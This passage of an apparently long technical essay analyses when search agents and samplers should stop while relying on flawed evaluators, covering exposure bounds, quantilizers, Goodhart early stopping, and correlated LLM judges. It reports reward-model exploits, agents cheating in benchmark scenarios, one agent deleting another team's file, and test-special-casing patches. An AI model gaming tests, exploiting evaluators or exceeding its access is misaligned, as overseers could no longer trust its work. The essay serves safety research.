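*DRNOISE* (2026) tests how search agents respond to a false document. One of its 100 tasks asks which supplier had a valid safety certificate and delivered all its March shipments on time. Two separate sets of records lead to Brindle Components, but the agent has to combine several documents to find this. The researchers then added one short trade review that names another company and changed nothing else.

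Accuracy fell from 96% to 26% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 82% to 16% for GPT-5.4, and from 89% to 1% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. GPT-5.4 averaged 4.5 searches instead of 7.1, and found a complete set of records on 16 tasks instead of 45. It retrieved at least one true record on every task, so it usually had a lead it could have followed further.

A simple model shows how stopping early can cause such errors. Suppose an agent needs $m$ more searches to refute a false claim, and has a probability $s$ of stopping before each one. It then accepts the claim with probability $1-(1-s)^m$. If it needs five searches and has a 20% chance of stopping before each, it accepts the claim 67% of the time. A larger search budget doesn't help because the agent stops before using the budget it has.

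Stopping too soon doesn't explain every failure. In two of the runs the researchers examined closely, the agent had already retrieved records that refuted the false answer but still gave that answer. When GPT-5.4 received all the relevant records at once, it answered every question correctly without the false document and 91% of them correctly with it.

Telling GPT-5.4 to verify its evidence raised its accuracy on the misleading tasks from 12% to 28% in a single set of runs. Instructions to check summaries against the underlying records raised it to 64% or 67%, but whoever wrote those instructions already knew what kind of document was misleading the agent.

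The search agent has an advantage over an agent that has only scores, because if it keeps reading, it can find records that contradict the false document. But its confidence that it has enough evidence is a poor guide to when to stop, because the false document makes the question look settled.

### Why a signal can still work

Real flaws often leave traces, although the two-world argument shows that they could be invisible. Exploits of a reward model may be repetitive, and a model using a loophole may commit to its answer unusually early. A signal that detects such traces can be useful even though it would fail in an artificial example without them.

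Researchers still need labels to show that the signal and the flaw occur together. Miao and colleagues used GPT-4's verdicts, Roh and Han used annotated evidence, and work on early-exit rules used problems with known answers. These labels don't have to come from the task at hand. HALT's checking model was trained on HotpotQA and also worked on two other datasets. But when Roh and Han switched from a small set of documents to all of Wikipedia, the model ended only 6.4% of HotpotQA searches, down from 67.6%.

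Even a good detector becomes less useful as the search gets longer. Suppose one catches 90% of the worthless candidates in the 5% example and never flags a good one. With 50 draws, discarding everything it flags raises the expected true value from 0.07 to 0.72, and the best number of draws rises from 4 to 14. With 500 draws, the expected true value is only 0.08 even with the detector, because the search has almost certainly found a worthless candidate that the detector misses. An agent without labels also wouldn't know whether its detector caught 90% of the worthless candidates or 10%.

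## What limits on the damage can be guaranteed without labels?

An agent with no checked examples can still limit the damage from a flawed evaluator if it assumes something about the flaw, such as how rare it is or how far the scores can differ from the true values. The guarantee depends on that assumption being true, which the agent can't confirm from its scores.

### Limiting exposure by limiting draws

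Suppose that each draw from the base sampler has a probability $p$ of being a harmful exploit, meaning a bad candidate that the evaluator may score highly. A stopping rule makes $T$ draws, and $T$ may depend on the scores. The agent can return an exploit only if it has drawn one, so

$$P(\text{returns an exploit}) \;\le\; E[\text{exploits drawn}] \;=\; \sum_{t \ge 1} P(T \ge t)\, p \;=\; p \times E[T].$$

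The middle step works because whether the rule makes draw $t$ doesn't depend on the result of that draw. Given that the draw is made, the chance of an exploit is therefore still $p$. This is a case of Wald's identity.

If $p$ is 1 in 10,000 and the rule makes 50 draws on average, the risk is at most 0.5%. This bound holds for any evaluator, even one that gives every exploit a perfect score.

If every exploit scores above the threshold, the bound is exact for a rule that accepts the first candidate above it, because the search ends at the first exploit it draws. This is why, in the earlier exponential example, where 1% of candidates exploited a flaw, a search of about 70 draws ended with a worthless candidate 70% of the time. Best-of-70 would choose a worthless candidate only about half the time, because it sometimes draws two or three exploits and can return only one.

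If $p$ is 0.01%, a developer who tolerates a 0.1% risk can divide that risk by $p$ and allow ten draws on average. But if one answer in 1,000 is good, finding one takes about 1,000 draws, and the risk could be as high as 10%. The guarantee is therefore useful only if exploits are much rarer than good answers.

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) applies the same limit to agents that choose actions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market, whether or not this causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks the actions that the base sampler would produce and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$, rather than taking the highest-scoring action. This multiplies the probability of any action by at most $1/q$. If the base sampler's expected harm is $h$, the quantilizer's is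 at most $h/q$, whatever form the harm takes.

A rule that accepts the first candidate in the top fraction $q$ also picks at random from that fraction, and it takes $1/q$ draws on average. The threshold rule of classical search theory is therefore a quantilizer. It also gets the highest average score for a given exposure. Any rule that averages 50 draws can multiply a candidate's probability of being chosen by at most 50, and the quantilizer gives that full increase to every candidate in the top 2%. Its choice is at the 99th percentile on average, compared with the 98th for best-of-50.

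### Where the exposure bound fails

The calculation needs $p$ to be the same on every draw. But $p$ can differ between tasks, and a stopping rule may lead the agent to make more draws on tasks where exploits are common. Suppose that 90% of tasks have no exploits and take two draws each. On the other 10%, one draw in 1,000 is an exploit and the agent makes 482 draws. Across all tasks, the average chance of an exploit is 1 in 10,000 and the average number of draws is 50. Multiplying these averages gives a limit of 0.5%, but the true risk is 3.8% if exploits always win. A developer has to apply the bound to each kind of task separately, or use the highest value of $p$ among them.

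Adaptive search causes a more serious problem because the scores change $p$. Yu, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute*, describe a search that adds each answer scoring above a set level to the language model's prompt before the model writes the next one. They prove that this can find a high-scoring answer in fewer draws than best-of-N, because later answers come from a better distribution than the first. But an exploit that scores above the level also goes into the prompt, and the model may imitate it.

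If $p_t$ is the chance of an exploit on draw $t$ given everything that came before, the risk is at most the expected sum of the $p_t$ over the draws made. If $p_t$ starts at 1 in 10,000 and grows by 10% each round, the bound for 50 rounds is 11.6%, compared with 0.5% if $p_t$ stays constant. At 20% growth, the bound passes 100% by round 42 and guarantees nothing. An agent could still use the simple formula if it knew a ceiling on $p_t$ that held whatever the earlier scores were, but an error rate from independent draws doesn't provide one.

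The bound also guarantees nothing useful when exploits are common. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, gives a rough idea of how often current agents cheat. Averaged over 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using.

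Even when the risk per draw is 0.8%, the upper limit on the risk from 50 draws is 40%. At 8.0% per draw, the limit passes 100% on the 13th draw, and at 62.8% it does so on the second. If every run had the average chance of cheating, the chance that at least one of ten runs cheats would be 8% with GPT-6.2 Astra and 57% with Gemini 4 Neon.

These rates give only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Gray Swan chose the 25 scenarios, and a developer's own tasks may offer more or fewer opportunities to cheat. An average rate of 8% could also mean that an agent always cheats in two scenarios and never in the other 23, in which case the number of draws would make no difference. And an evaluator might catch some of the cheating. Still, even the lowest of these rates is 80 times higher than 1 in 10,000. The exposure bound therefore seems better suited to rare and severe harms than to everyday shortcuts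 like special-casing a test.

### Stopping reinforcement learning at a safe angle

Reinforcement learning changes a system's behaviour gradually, so there is no count of independent draws to limit. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) instead assumes that the developer knows roughly how far the proxy reward, which training maximises, can differ from the true reward.

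They measure the difference between two reward functions as an angle. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and we can describe it by a list of numbers $\eta$ giving how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. A reward function is also a list, $R$, with one number for each action in each state. The policy's expected total reward is $\eta \cdot R$, so training on a reward means moving $\eta$ as far as possible in the direction of $R$. The angle between two reward functions is the angle between their directions, after removing any part of each that adds the same amount to every policy's total reward. If the angle is zero, both reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

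The possible values of $\eta$ form a solid with flat faces. Steepest-ascent training first moves straight in the direction of the proxy reward, which also raises the true reward if the angle between the proxy and true rewards is below 90°. When training reaches a face of the solid, it has to turn and move along that face, and each further turn takes it further from the proxy's direction.

Suppose training is now moving at an angle $\alpha$ to the proxy, and the true reward lies within $\theta$ of the proxy. If $\alpha + \theta$ is more than 90°, at least one of the possible true rewards is falling. Training can observe $\alpha$ from how much proxy reward it gains per unit of distance. The rule is to stop at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which

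$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1}) - J_1(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} \;<\; \sin\theta \,\lVert R_1 \rVert,$$

where $J_1$ is the expected proxy reward and $R_1$ is the proxy itself. If $\theta$ is 30°, training stops when it gains less than half as much per unit of distance as it would by moving straight along the proxy. If $\theta$ is 10°, it can continue until the gain falls to 17%.

If the assumption about $\theta$ is correct, this rule is guaranteed to stop training before the true reward starts to fall. Karwowski and colleagues also prove that no other stopping point on the same path has a better worst case, provided the gain per unit of distance keeps shrinking during training. Steepest ascent meets this condition, and they expect most training methods to meet it approximately.

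Stopping early can also forgo true reward. For rewards of length 1, they give a limit on how far the final policy $\pi_n$ falls short of the best one:

$$J_0(\pi_\star) - J_0(\pi_n) \;\le\; \text{diameter} - \lVert \eta_n - \eta_0 \rVert \cos\theta.$$

Here $J_0$ is the true reward, and the diameter is the greatest distance between any two points of the solid. This holds while training moves in a straight line, because each unit of distance then adds $\cos\theta$ to the true reward, but after a turn each unit may add less. A safer version replaces $\cos\theta$ with $\cos(\varphi + \theta)$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the proxy and the overall displacement from the starting point. Either way, the limit is loose if training stops close to where it started.

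The rule forgoes reward because it guards against lowering any true reward that lies within $\theta$ of the proxy. Suppose $\theta$ is 30° and the direction of training is now 70° from the proxy. The rule stops here because the true reward could be as much as 100° from the current direction, in which case each further step would lower it slightly. It also stops if the true reward is only 40° away, even though each step would then raise it by more than three quarters of the most a step could.

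Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids with up to 14 squares on a side, using 30,400 combinations of environment, true reward and proxy. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases without early stopping, and never fell with it. But stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of environment, and lost less when the angle was small. About four in five cases would have had no decline anyway, so the rule makes sense mainly where a decline would be very harmful, and Karwowski and colleagues recommend it only for such uses.

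They also knew both rewards, so they could give the rule the right angle. If the real angle is larger than the one assumed, the result can be as bad as having no stopping rule. Calculating $\eta$ is practical in a small grid, but in a large environment a developer would have to estimate it from many trial runs.

Some researchers object that the angle assumption leaves out the failures that matter most. In a well-known story, British officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras until people began to breed them. The count of dead cobras was a good measure until breeding began and a terrible one afterwards, rather than slightly wrong throughout. If a proxy were close to the truth everywhere, there would be little need to stop searching. When every score is within $\epsilon$ of the true value, the candidate with the highest score is at most $2\epsilon$ worse than the best one, however long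 the search.

The angle partly covers such cases, because it compares the rewards over all states and actions, including ones the system has never tried. A bounty that fails once people breed cobras would therefore have a large angle from the true goal, even if the two agreed perfectly beforehand. The theorem still holds, but a developer can't find the angle by checking ordinary behaviour. Someone would have to judge outcomes that haven't happened yet or, as Karwowski and colleagues suggest, keep measuring the true reward as training reaches new behaviour, which requires labels.

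### Continuing to search but choosing cautiously

Stopping early protects against the evaluator's errors by using the evaluator less. An agent could instead draw as many candidates as it likes and choose among them by a rule other than taking the highest score. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) works out how well this can work.

They assume a limit on $\epsilon^2$, the average squared error of the scores over the base sampler's output. The guarantee also depends on coverage, which measures how often the base sampler produces the kind of answer we want. For a target source of answers $\pi^\star$ and base sampler $\pi$, it is

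$$C = E_{y \sim \pi^\star}\!\left[\frac{\pi^\star(y)}{\pi(y)}\right].$$

If the target is a random good answer and one answer in 100 from the base sampler is good, $C$ is 100. For any method of choosing an answer, Huang and colleagues construct a case in which the result falls short of the target by at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\epsilon^2}$. With $C = 100$ and a typical error $\epsilon$ of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, no method can guarantee a shortfall below 0.05, even with unlimited computing power.

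For best-of-N, the shortfall is at most on the order of

$$\frac{C}{N} + \sqrt{N\epsilon^2},$$

ignoring logarithms and the scale of the scores. The first term shrinks as the search becomes more likely to find a good answer. The second grows because best-of-N can make any answer up to $N$ times as likely as before, including the ones with the largest errors. This is the exposure bound again with a weaker assumption. If the only errors are exploits that occur once in 10,000 draws and are overrated by 1, $\epsilon^2$ is 0.0001. With 50 draws, the exposure bound limits the expected loss to 0.005, while $\sqrt{N\epsilon^2}$ gives 0.07. The second figure is larger because an average squared error doesn't reveal whether the errors are rare and large or common and small.

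Even with the best choice of $N$, the shortfall of best-of-N can be as large as $\epsilon^{2/3}$, up to constants and logarithms. Huang and colleagues' own method, InferenceTimePessimism, brings it down to the order of $\epsilon$ when coverage is good. For $\epsilon = 0.001$, that is the difference between 0.01 and 0.001. It works as follows:

1. Draw $N$ candidates and score them.
2. Find the cutoff $\lambda$ at which the weights $w = \max(0, (\text{score} - \lambda)/\beta)$ average 1. The developer chooses $\beta$, and a larger value means more caution.
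3. Go through the candidates in order and accept each with probability $w/M$, where $M$ is the largest weight that any score could have.
4. Return the first candidate accepted. If there is none, return an ordinary draw.

Candidates scoring below the cutoff are never selected, and above it the probability of selection rises linearly with the score. No candidate becomes more than about $M$ times as likely as under the base sampler. Since $M$ depends on $\beta$ and barely on $N$, extra draws make the cutoff more accurate without adding much exposure to scoring errors. The shortfall in true value is at most on the order of $\sqrt{C\epsilon^2} + \beta C + \epsilon^2/\beta$ for any sufficiently large $N$. True value can still fall as $N$ grows, but the bound still holds.

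This method is also, in effect, a stopping rule. Step 3 examines $M$ candidates on average before it accepts one, so by Wald's identity, the risk of returning an exploit is at most about $p \times M$. Additional draws are safe here because they only help set the cutoff.

In the earlier example, where the top-scoring 5% of candidates are worthless, the best value of $\beta$ is about 0.13. On average, the method then examines 3.9 candidates and returns one worth 0.65, however large $N$ is. That is better than best-of-4 (0.62) but worse than a simple threshold set at the best level (0.69). If $\beta$ is 0.005, the expected true value falls to 0.23. So a developer has to find the right $\beta$ instead of the right number of draws. The best $\beta$ is $\sqrt{\epsilon^2/C}$, up to a constant, and they can't calculate $\epsilon$ or $C$ from the scores.

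Huang and colleagues tested the cautious method on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with four reward models and up to 8,192 draws. With the language model Phi-3-Mini and the weakest reward model, best-of-N lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 5.6% relative to ordinary sampling, while the cautious method left it about the same (0.9% higher). With the strongest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the cautious method raised it by 12.4%. Many of the differences were not statistically significant, and the comparison used the best $\beta$ for each setting, which takes labels to find.

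### Penalising unfamiliar answers

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) argues that Huang and colleagues' method is too conservative because it holds back all unusual answers, whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge them. The paper instead lowers the scores of individual answers. Its method trains a small network on the language model's ordinary answers to predict the reward model's internal representation of them. The network predicts badly when an answer is unlike those it has seen, so its squared error measures how unfamiliar the answer is. The system subtracts a multiple of this error from each answer's score and picks the answer with the highest result.

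Training the network requires prompts and sampled answers but no labels. Yu, Wu and Block trained it on problems from GSM8K, then used it on GSM8K and two harder sets. The language model was Llama-3.2-3B, and the reward model was the weakest of the four in Huang and colleagues' tests. The table shows accuracy at the best number of draws and at 512 draws.

| Problems | Reward model alone | Score minus penalty | Penalty alone |
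|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty reduced the decline in every case but didn't eliminate it. On the two harder sets, the best results came from ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer. That suggests the reward model was close to useless there, and that the penalty worked mainly by replacing it.

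It is also unclear what the penalty detects. In one example, the reward model's top choice out of 1,000 was a long, wrong answer that didn't give its result in the required format. The penalty moved it down to 996th and raised a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th to first. A simple format check might have achieved some of the same improvement.

Accuracy also depends on the strength of the penalty. On GSM8K, it was 72.5% at 512 draws with a weak penalty and 81.0% with a strong one, and a developer without labels wouldn't know which to use. A network that predicted more accurately was a slightly worse guide, apparently because it also learned to predict unusual answers well.

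Yu, Wu and Block prove that their method beats best-of-N in a simplified setting where the true reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features. Its advantage grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln N}$, where $N$ is the number of draws. The proof needs strong conditions on the reward model and the network, which amount to assuming that the answers scored wrongly are also unfamiliar. The penalty on unfamiliar answers misses exploits that look ordinary, and it lowers the score of the best answer if that answer is unlike anything the model usually writes.

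### When suppliers choose what to reveal

The discussion so far has assumed that nobody is trying to get a particular candidate accepted. But when an agent shops for a product or hires a contractor, each supplier wants it to stop at their offer. *Intrinsic Robustness of Prophet Inequality to Strategic Reward Signaling* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) studies how this affects threshold rules. The searcher announces a threshold, then looks at suppliers one at a time and can't go back. Each supplier decides how much to reveal about its offer but can't lie, and the searcher accepts the first offer whose expected value reaches the threshold.

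A supplier does best by grouping its good offers together. It chooses a cutoff such that the average offer above it equals the threshold, then reveals only whether its offer is above or below the cutoff. Suppose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the threshold is 0.8. Each supplier will reveal only whether its offer is worth at least 0.6. Offers that meet this cutoff are worth 0.8 on average, so the searcher accepts them. It therefore accepts two offers in five, whereas with full disclosure it would accept one in five, worth 0.9 on average. If the threshold is no higher than the average offer, suppliers reveal nothing.

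Tang and colleagues look for thresholds that guarantee the searcher half the expected reward of the prophet in the earlier inequalities when suppliers reveal everything. If all offers come from the same distribution, one such threshold also guarantees half when suppliers are strategic, and no fixed threshold can guarantee more in both cases. If the distributions differ, a threshold of half the prophet's expected reward guarantees at least $(1 - 1/e)/2$, or about 32%, of that reward against strategic suppliers. None of the standard thresholds does better, but it is an open question whether some other threshold could.

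When each look reduces the searcher's payoff, the threshold it should use depends on which kind of supplier it faces. Suppose that each look subtracts 0.02 and there is no limit on the number of suppliers. The reservation value is then 0.8, and a searcher who uses it as the threshold nets 0.8 on average under full disclosure but 0.75 against strategic suppliers. A searcher who expects strategic suppliers can raise the threshold to 0.9. Suppliers respond by moving their cutoff from 0.6 to 0.8, so the searcher accepts exactly the offers it would have accepted under full disclosure and again nets 0.8. But if the suppliers are in fact fully open, a threshold of 0.9 makes the search too long and nets only 0.75.

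The damage is limited because suppliers can't lie and the searcher knows what each is choosing to hide. Its estimate of an offer's value is therefore right on average, although less precise than it could be. These assumptions may be realistic where law or reputation keeps suppliers honest. They don't fit a patch that passes a test by returning the expected answer. Such a patch makes the agent's estimate wrong, and Tang and colleagues' guarantees don't cover that case.

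## Does agreement among several evaluators make it safe to stop?

An agent that can't check an answer can still try the problem several times and see whether the answers agree. If ten attempts at a math problem all give 42, stopping seems reasonable. Self-consistency, a widely used method, samples a fixed number of answers and returns the most common one. It needs no reward model or tests, only a way to tell whether two answers are the same.

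### Stopping when one answer leads

A fixed number of draws wastes effort when the first few answers agree. Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, derive a rule for stopping earlier. Suppose a model gives only two different answers to a question, and the agent knows that the more common one has probability $p_1$ but not which one it is. Each draw multiplies the odds in favour of the answer drawn by $p_1/(1-p_1)$, so opposing draws cancel and only the lead matters. To identify the more common answer with probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent should stop when the lead reaches

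$$\frac{\ln((1-\delta)/\delta)}{\ln(p_1/(1-p_1))},$$

rounded up. At 95% confidence, that is a lead of 3 if $p_1$ is 80%, which takes about 5 draws on average. If $p_1$ is 60%, the agent needs a lead of 8, which takes about 37.

With more than two answers, the exact calculation has to consider every way of matching the observed answers to the model's probabilities, and the number of ways grows explosively. Huang, Ma and Zhou instead track three numbers: the count of the leading answer, the count of the runner-up, and the total for everything else. They prove that, for very high confidence, this needs no more draws than the exact calculation. In both cases the number is approximately

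$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{(p_1-p_2)\,\ln(p_1/p_2)},$$

where $p_2$ is the probability of the second most common answer. Two counts are enough because the hardest possibility to rule out is that the leader and the runner-up are in the wrong order.

In a simulation, a model gave one answer half the time, another 20% of the time, and six others more rarely. At 95% confidence, the rule took 12.4 draws on average, compared with 12.1 for the exact calculation. An earlier rule that doesn't use the probabilities took 24.6, but it found the most common answer 99.5% of the time, more often than required.

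A real agent doesn't know these probabilities for a new question, but it can learn what they usually look like from the model's answers to earlier questions, even without knowing which of those answers were correct. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, the rule drew 6.2 answers on average from Qwen-2.5-72B at 99% confidence. It found the model's most common answer 99.5% of the time, but the answer it returned was correct only 88.1% of the time.

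The confidence level is therefore the confidence that the rule has found the model's most common answer, which may be wrong. If a model chooses between two answers and gives the wrong one 60% of the time, a single draw is right 40% of the time. The 37 draws that the rule takes at 95% confidence lower the chance of a right answer to 4%. Iyengar examined thousands of answers from Llama-3-8B to each problem in a sample from MATH. At least one answer was correct on 98% of the problems, but the majority answer was correct on only about 43%. Huang, Ma and Zhou leave open how to extend their rule to questions where the most common answer is wrong.

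### Using frequency to filter scores

Frequency can also protect a search from a reward model's rarest errors. Di, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-Majority*, combine the two in three steps:

1. Draw $N$ answers and group the ones that are the same.
2. Discard every answer whose share of the draws is below a threshold $\alpha$.
3. Return the remaining answer with the highest reward score.

This helps because a small average error limits how far the reward model can misjudge a common answer. Let $\epsilon^2$ again be the average squared error of the scores over the base sampler's output. If the sampler gives an answer with probability at least $\alpha$ and the reward model misjudges it by $\Delta$, that answer alone adds at least $\alpha\Delta^2$ to the average, so $\Delta$ can't exceed $\epsilon/\sqrt{\alpha}$. With $\epsilon = 0.02$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, the reward model can't overrate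 any such answer by more than 0.2. This limit doesn't depend on $N$, whereas best-of-N finds rarer and larger errors as $N$ grows. Di and colleagues prove that no method has a better worst case, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

In a test on the 500 problems of MATH-500, a small Qwen model wrote 500 answers to each problem. Best-of-N got 83.6% right, majority voting 86.4%, and the combined method between 86.0% and 87.4%, depending on the threshold. The combined method therefore solved at most five more problems than majority voting. On harder competition problems, best-of-N tended to get worse as the number of answers per problem rose from 100 to 2,000, while the combined method stayed fairly steady.

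The threshold has to be lower than the frequency of the right answer, which an agent can't measure without labels. Filtering also doesn't remove a wrong answer that the model gives often and the reward model scores highly.

### Judges that share a blind spot

Two proofs of the same theorem, or two patches for the same bug, are rarely identical, so an agent that writes them can't easily count matching answers. It can instead ask several judges and stop at the first candidate they all accept. Their agreement is weaker evidence that the candidate is correct if they tend to make the same mistakes.

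Suppose one candidate in ten is correct, and each judge accepts 90% of correct candidates and 20% of wrong ones. The table compares judges whose errors are independent with judges who share a blind spot, so that 5% of wrong candidates fool all of them. That 5% is included in each judge's 20%, and the judges make their other mistakes independently.

| Judges who must all accept | Accepted candidates that are correct: independent errors | Accepted candidates that are correct: shared blind spot |
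|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 69% | 55% |
| 3 | 91% | 60% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 57% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 44% |

If the judges share a blind spot, precision peaks at three judges and then falls. By that point, nearly all the wrong candidates that still pass fool every judge, so adding another judge mostly removes correct candidates. In practice, judges probably also tend to reject the same correct candidates, so precision would fall more slowly.

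Real judges look more like the last column. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 pairs, and 90.9% of those unanimous verdicts matched the majority of 100 people. Unanimous verdicts from independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree, so some of the apparent errors may be reasonable readings.

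A standard formula converts $n$ judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. For Kohli's panel, $\rho$ was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above $1/\rho$, or about 2.6. The formula describes how much averaging reduces random variation, and it doesn't predict how often the majority is right.

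More accurate judges can share more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At that correlation, the three provided as much evidence as about 1.4 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that, among older models, more accurate ones agreed more often when both were wrong.

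Choosing judges from different companies did little to make their errors more independent. The average error correlation was 0.42 between frontier models from different providers and 0.40 between Google's own models. It was only 0.07 between a frontier model and a small open one. But the small models also made more errors, and a panel of six frontier and five small judges was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges.

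A majority vote can be less accurate than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of questions about Colombian law correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. On questions that models got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

### Where agreement is better evidence

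Votes are more reliable when the judges can compare an answer with a reference answer, which an agent without labels doesn't have. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), eleven models judged whether a final answer meant the same as a reference answer. Their majority matched human verdicts on 96.0% of 400 conversations, compared with 92.5% for the best single judge. When all eleven agreed, they matched the human verdict 99.1% of the time.

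An AI system can get some of the benefit by having other models solve the problem instead of judging a solution. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models from different developers each solve a problem once without seeing one another's work. The system then looked at twelve candidate answers from one model and picked one that matched the panel's most common answer. On 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, this was right 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for a majority vote among the twelve candidates. No method of choosing among the candidates could have done better than the panel, because all twelve were wrong on the other problems.

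Agreement still can't reveal a mistake that every solver makes. Let $a$ be the average accuracy of $M$ models, $\rho$ the correlation of their errors, and $s$ the chance that a model that errs gives the wrong answer that the others also tend to give. Liu estimates the chance that all of them agree on a wrong answer as

$$s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1} \frac{(1-a)k + j}{k + j}, \qquad k = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1.$$

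For four models with 70% accuracy and $s = 0.8$, this is 0.3% if their errors are independent and 5% if $\rho$ is 0.5. The measured rate was zero on two AIME competitions, 0.4% on MATH-500, 3.0% on the science questions of GPQA, and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test.

Models seem much easier to fool when they read a wrong solution than when they solve the problem separately. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight language models on 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500, and a third of the answers convinced at least six of the models. Liu and Iyengar studied different models, so the comparison is rough. But a plausible argument can lead every reader to the same mistake, while models working separately have to reach it without that help.

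### When a majority vote lowers precision

Iyengar also gives an exact condition for when voting backfires. Let $T_k$ be the chance that a majority of $k$ judgments accepts a correct candidate, and $F_k$ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Voting lowers the precision ceiling, the share of accepted candidates that are correct, exactly when

$$\frac{F_k}{F_1} > \frac{T_k}{T_1}.$$

A majority vote reinforces the more common judgment of a candidate. If most judgments of a wrong candidate are favourable, adding votes makes the system more likely to accept it.

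In Iyengar's example, 60% of wrong candidates each have a 75% chance of being accepted by a judge, and the rest each have a 5% chance. A single judge therefore accepts 47% of wrong candidates on average, while a majority vote among very many judges accepts 60%. Suppose that every judge accepts the same nine in ten correct candidates, so voting doesn't change how many of them are accepted. If 40% of all candidates are correct, the chance that an accepted candidate is correct falls from 56% with one judge to 50% with the vote.

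Voting can still be worthwhile when it accepts more wrong candidates. If every correct candidate gets a favourable judgment 60% of the time, a large vote accepts all of them. With the same wrong candidates as before, the ceiling rises from 46% to 53%.

With the eight real judges, the effect of voting differed by subject. Iyengar compared one judgment from a randomly chosen judge with a majority of nine such judgments. On MATH-500, voting raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct ones. The ceiling fell on 61% of the problems, but the average barely changed. On GPQA, voting cut the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a quarter and raised the ceiling on 86% of the questions. An agent can't tell from the votes which of these situations it is in, because it doesn't know which candidates are correct.

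### Sixteen votes at the Mathematical Olympiad

The most detailed test of stopping on agreement comes from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, entered a system built from three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra: the general release, one with extra training on example proofs, and one with extra reinforcement learning. The system wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without a proof checker.

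For each problem, the search worked as follows:

1. The three versions write 384 proofs between them, using eight different prompts.
2. The two specially trained versions each judge every proof eight times, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for one with serious errors.
3. If all 16 judgments of a proof are 1, the system accepts it, and the search ends when the current round does.
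4. Otherwise, the system takes up to 16 of the highest-scoring proofs so far, adds the judges' criticisms, and has the three versions write 192 revisions. It then judges these in the same way, for at most eight rounds in all.

If no proof is accepted, the highest-scoring one becomes the submission.

Moshkov and colleagues audited this rule on 300 proofs from a practice run on 30 problems. They included all 25 proofs the system had accepted and 275 it hadn't, with a deliberately large share of difficult, high-scoring ones. They treated the verdicts of a separate jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 as true.

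| Favourable judgments needed | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

The jury gave 23 of the 25 accepted proofs full marks. Lowering the threshold to 14 favourable judgments would have added about 27 correct proofs and about 28 wrong ones from this set, reducing precision from 92% to roughly 62%.

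The strict rule makes sense because a false acceptance is harder to correct than a false rejection. A false acceptance ends the search on that problem, and no later step writes a replacement. After a false rejection, the proof stays in the pool with a high score, so the system can revise it, or submit it if nothing better turns up. In the practice run, five problems had no accepted proof after eight rounds, but their highest-scoring proofs still earned 21 of a possible 35 points from the jury.

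A false rejection does little harm only if the system keeps the rejected proof. Moshkov and colleagues tried to save computing power by giving each first-round proof three quick judgments and keeping the best 32. They tested this on problems that the full system had solved by revising an earlier proof. On 44% of these problems, the screening discarded the proof that had led to the accepted one.

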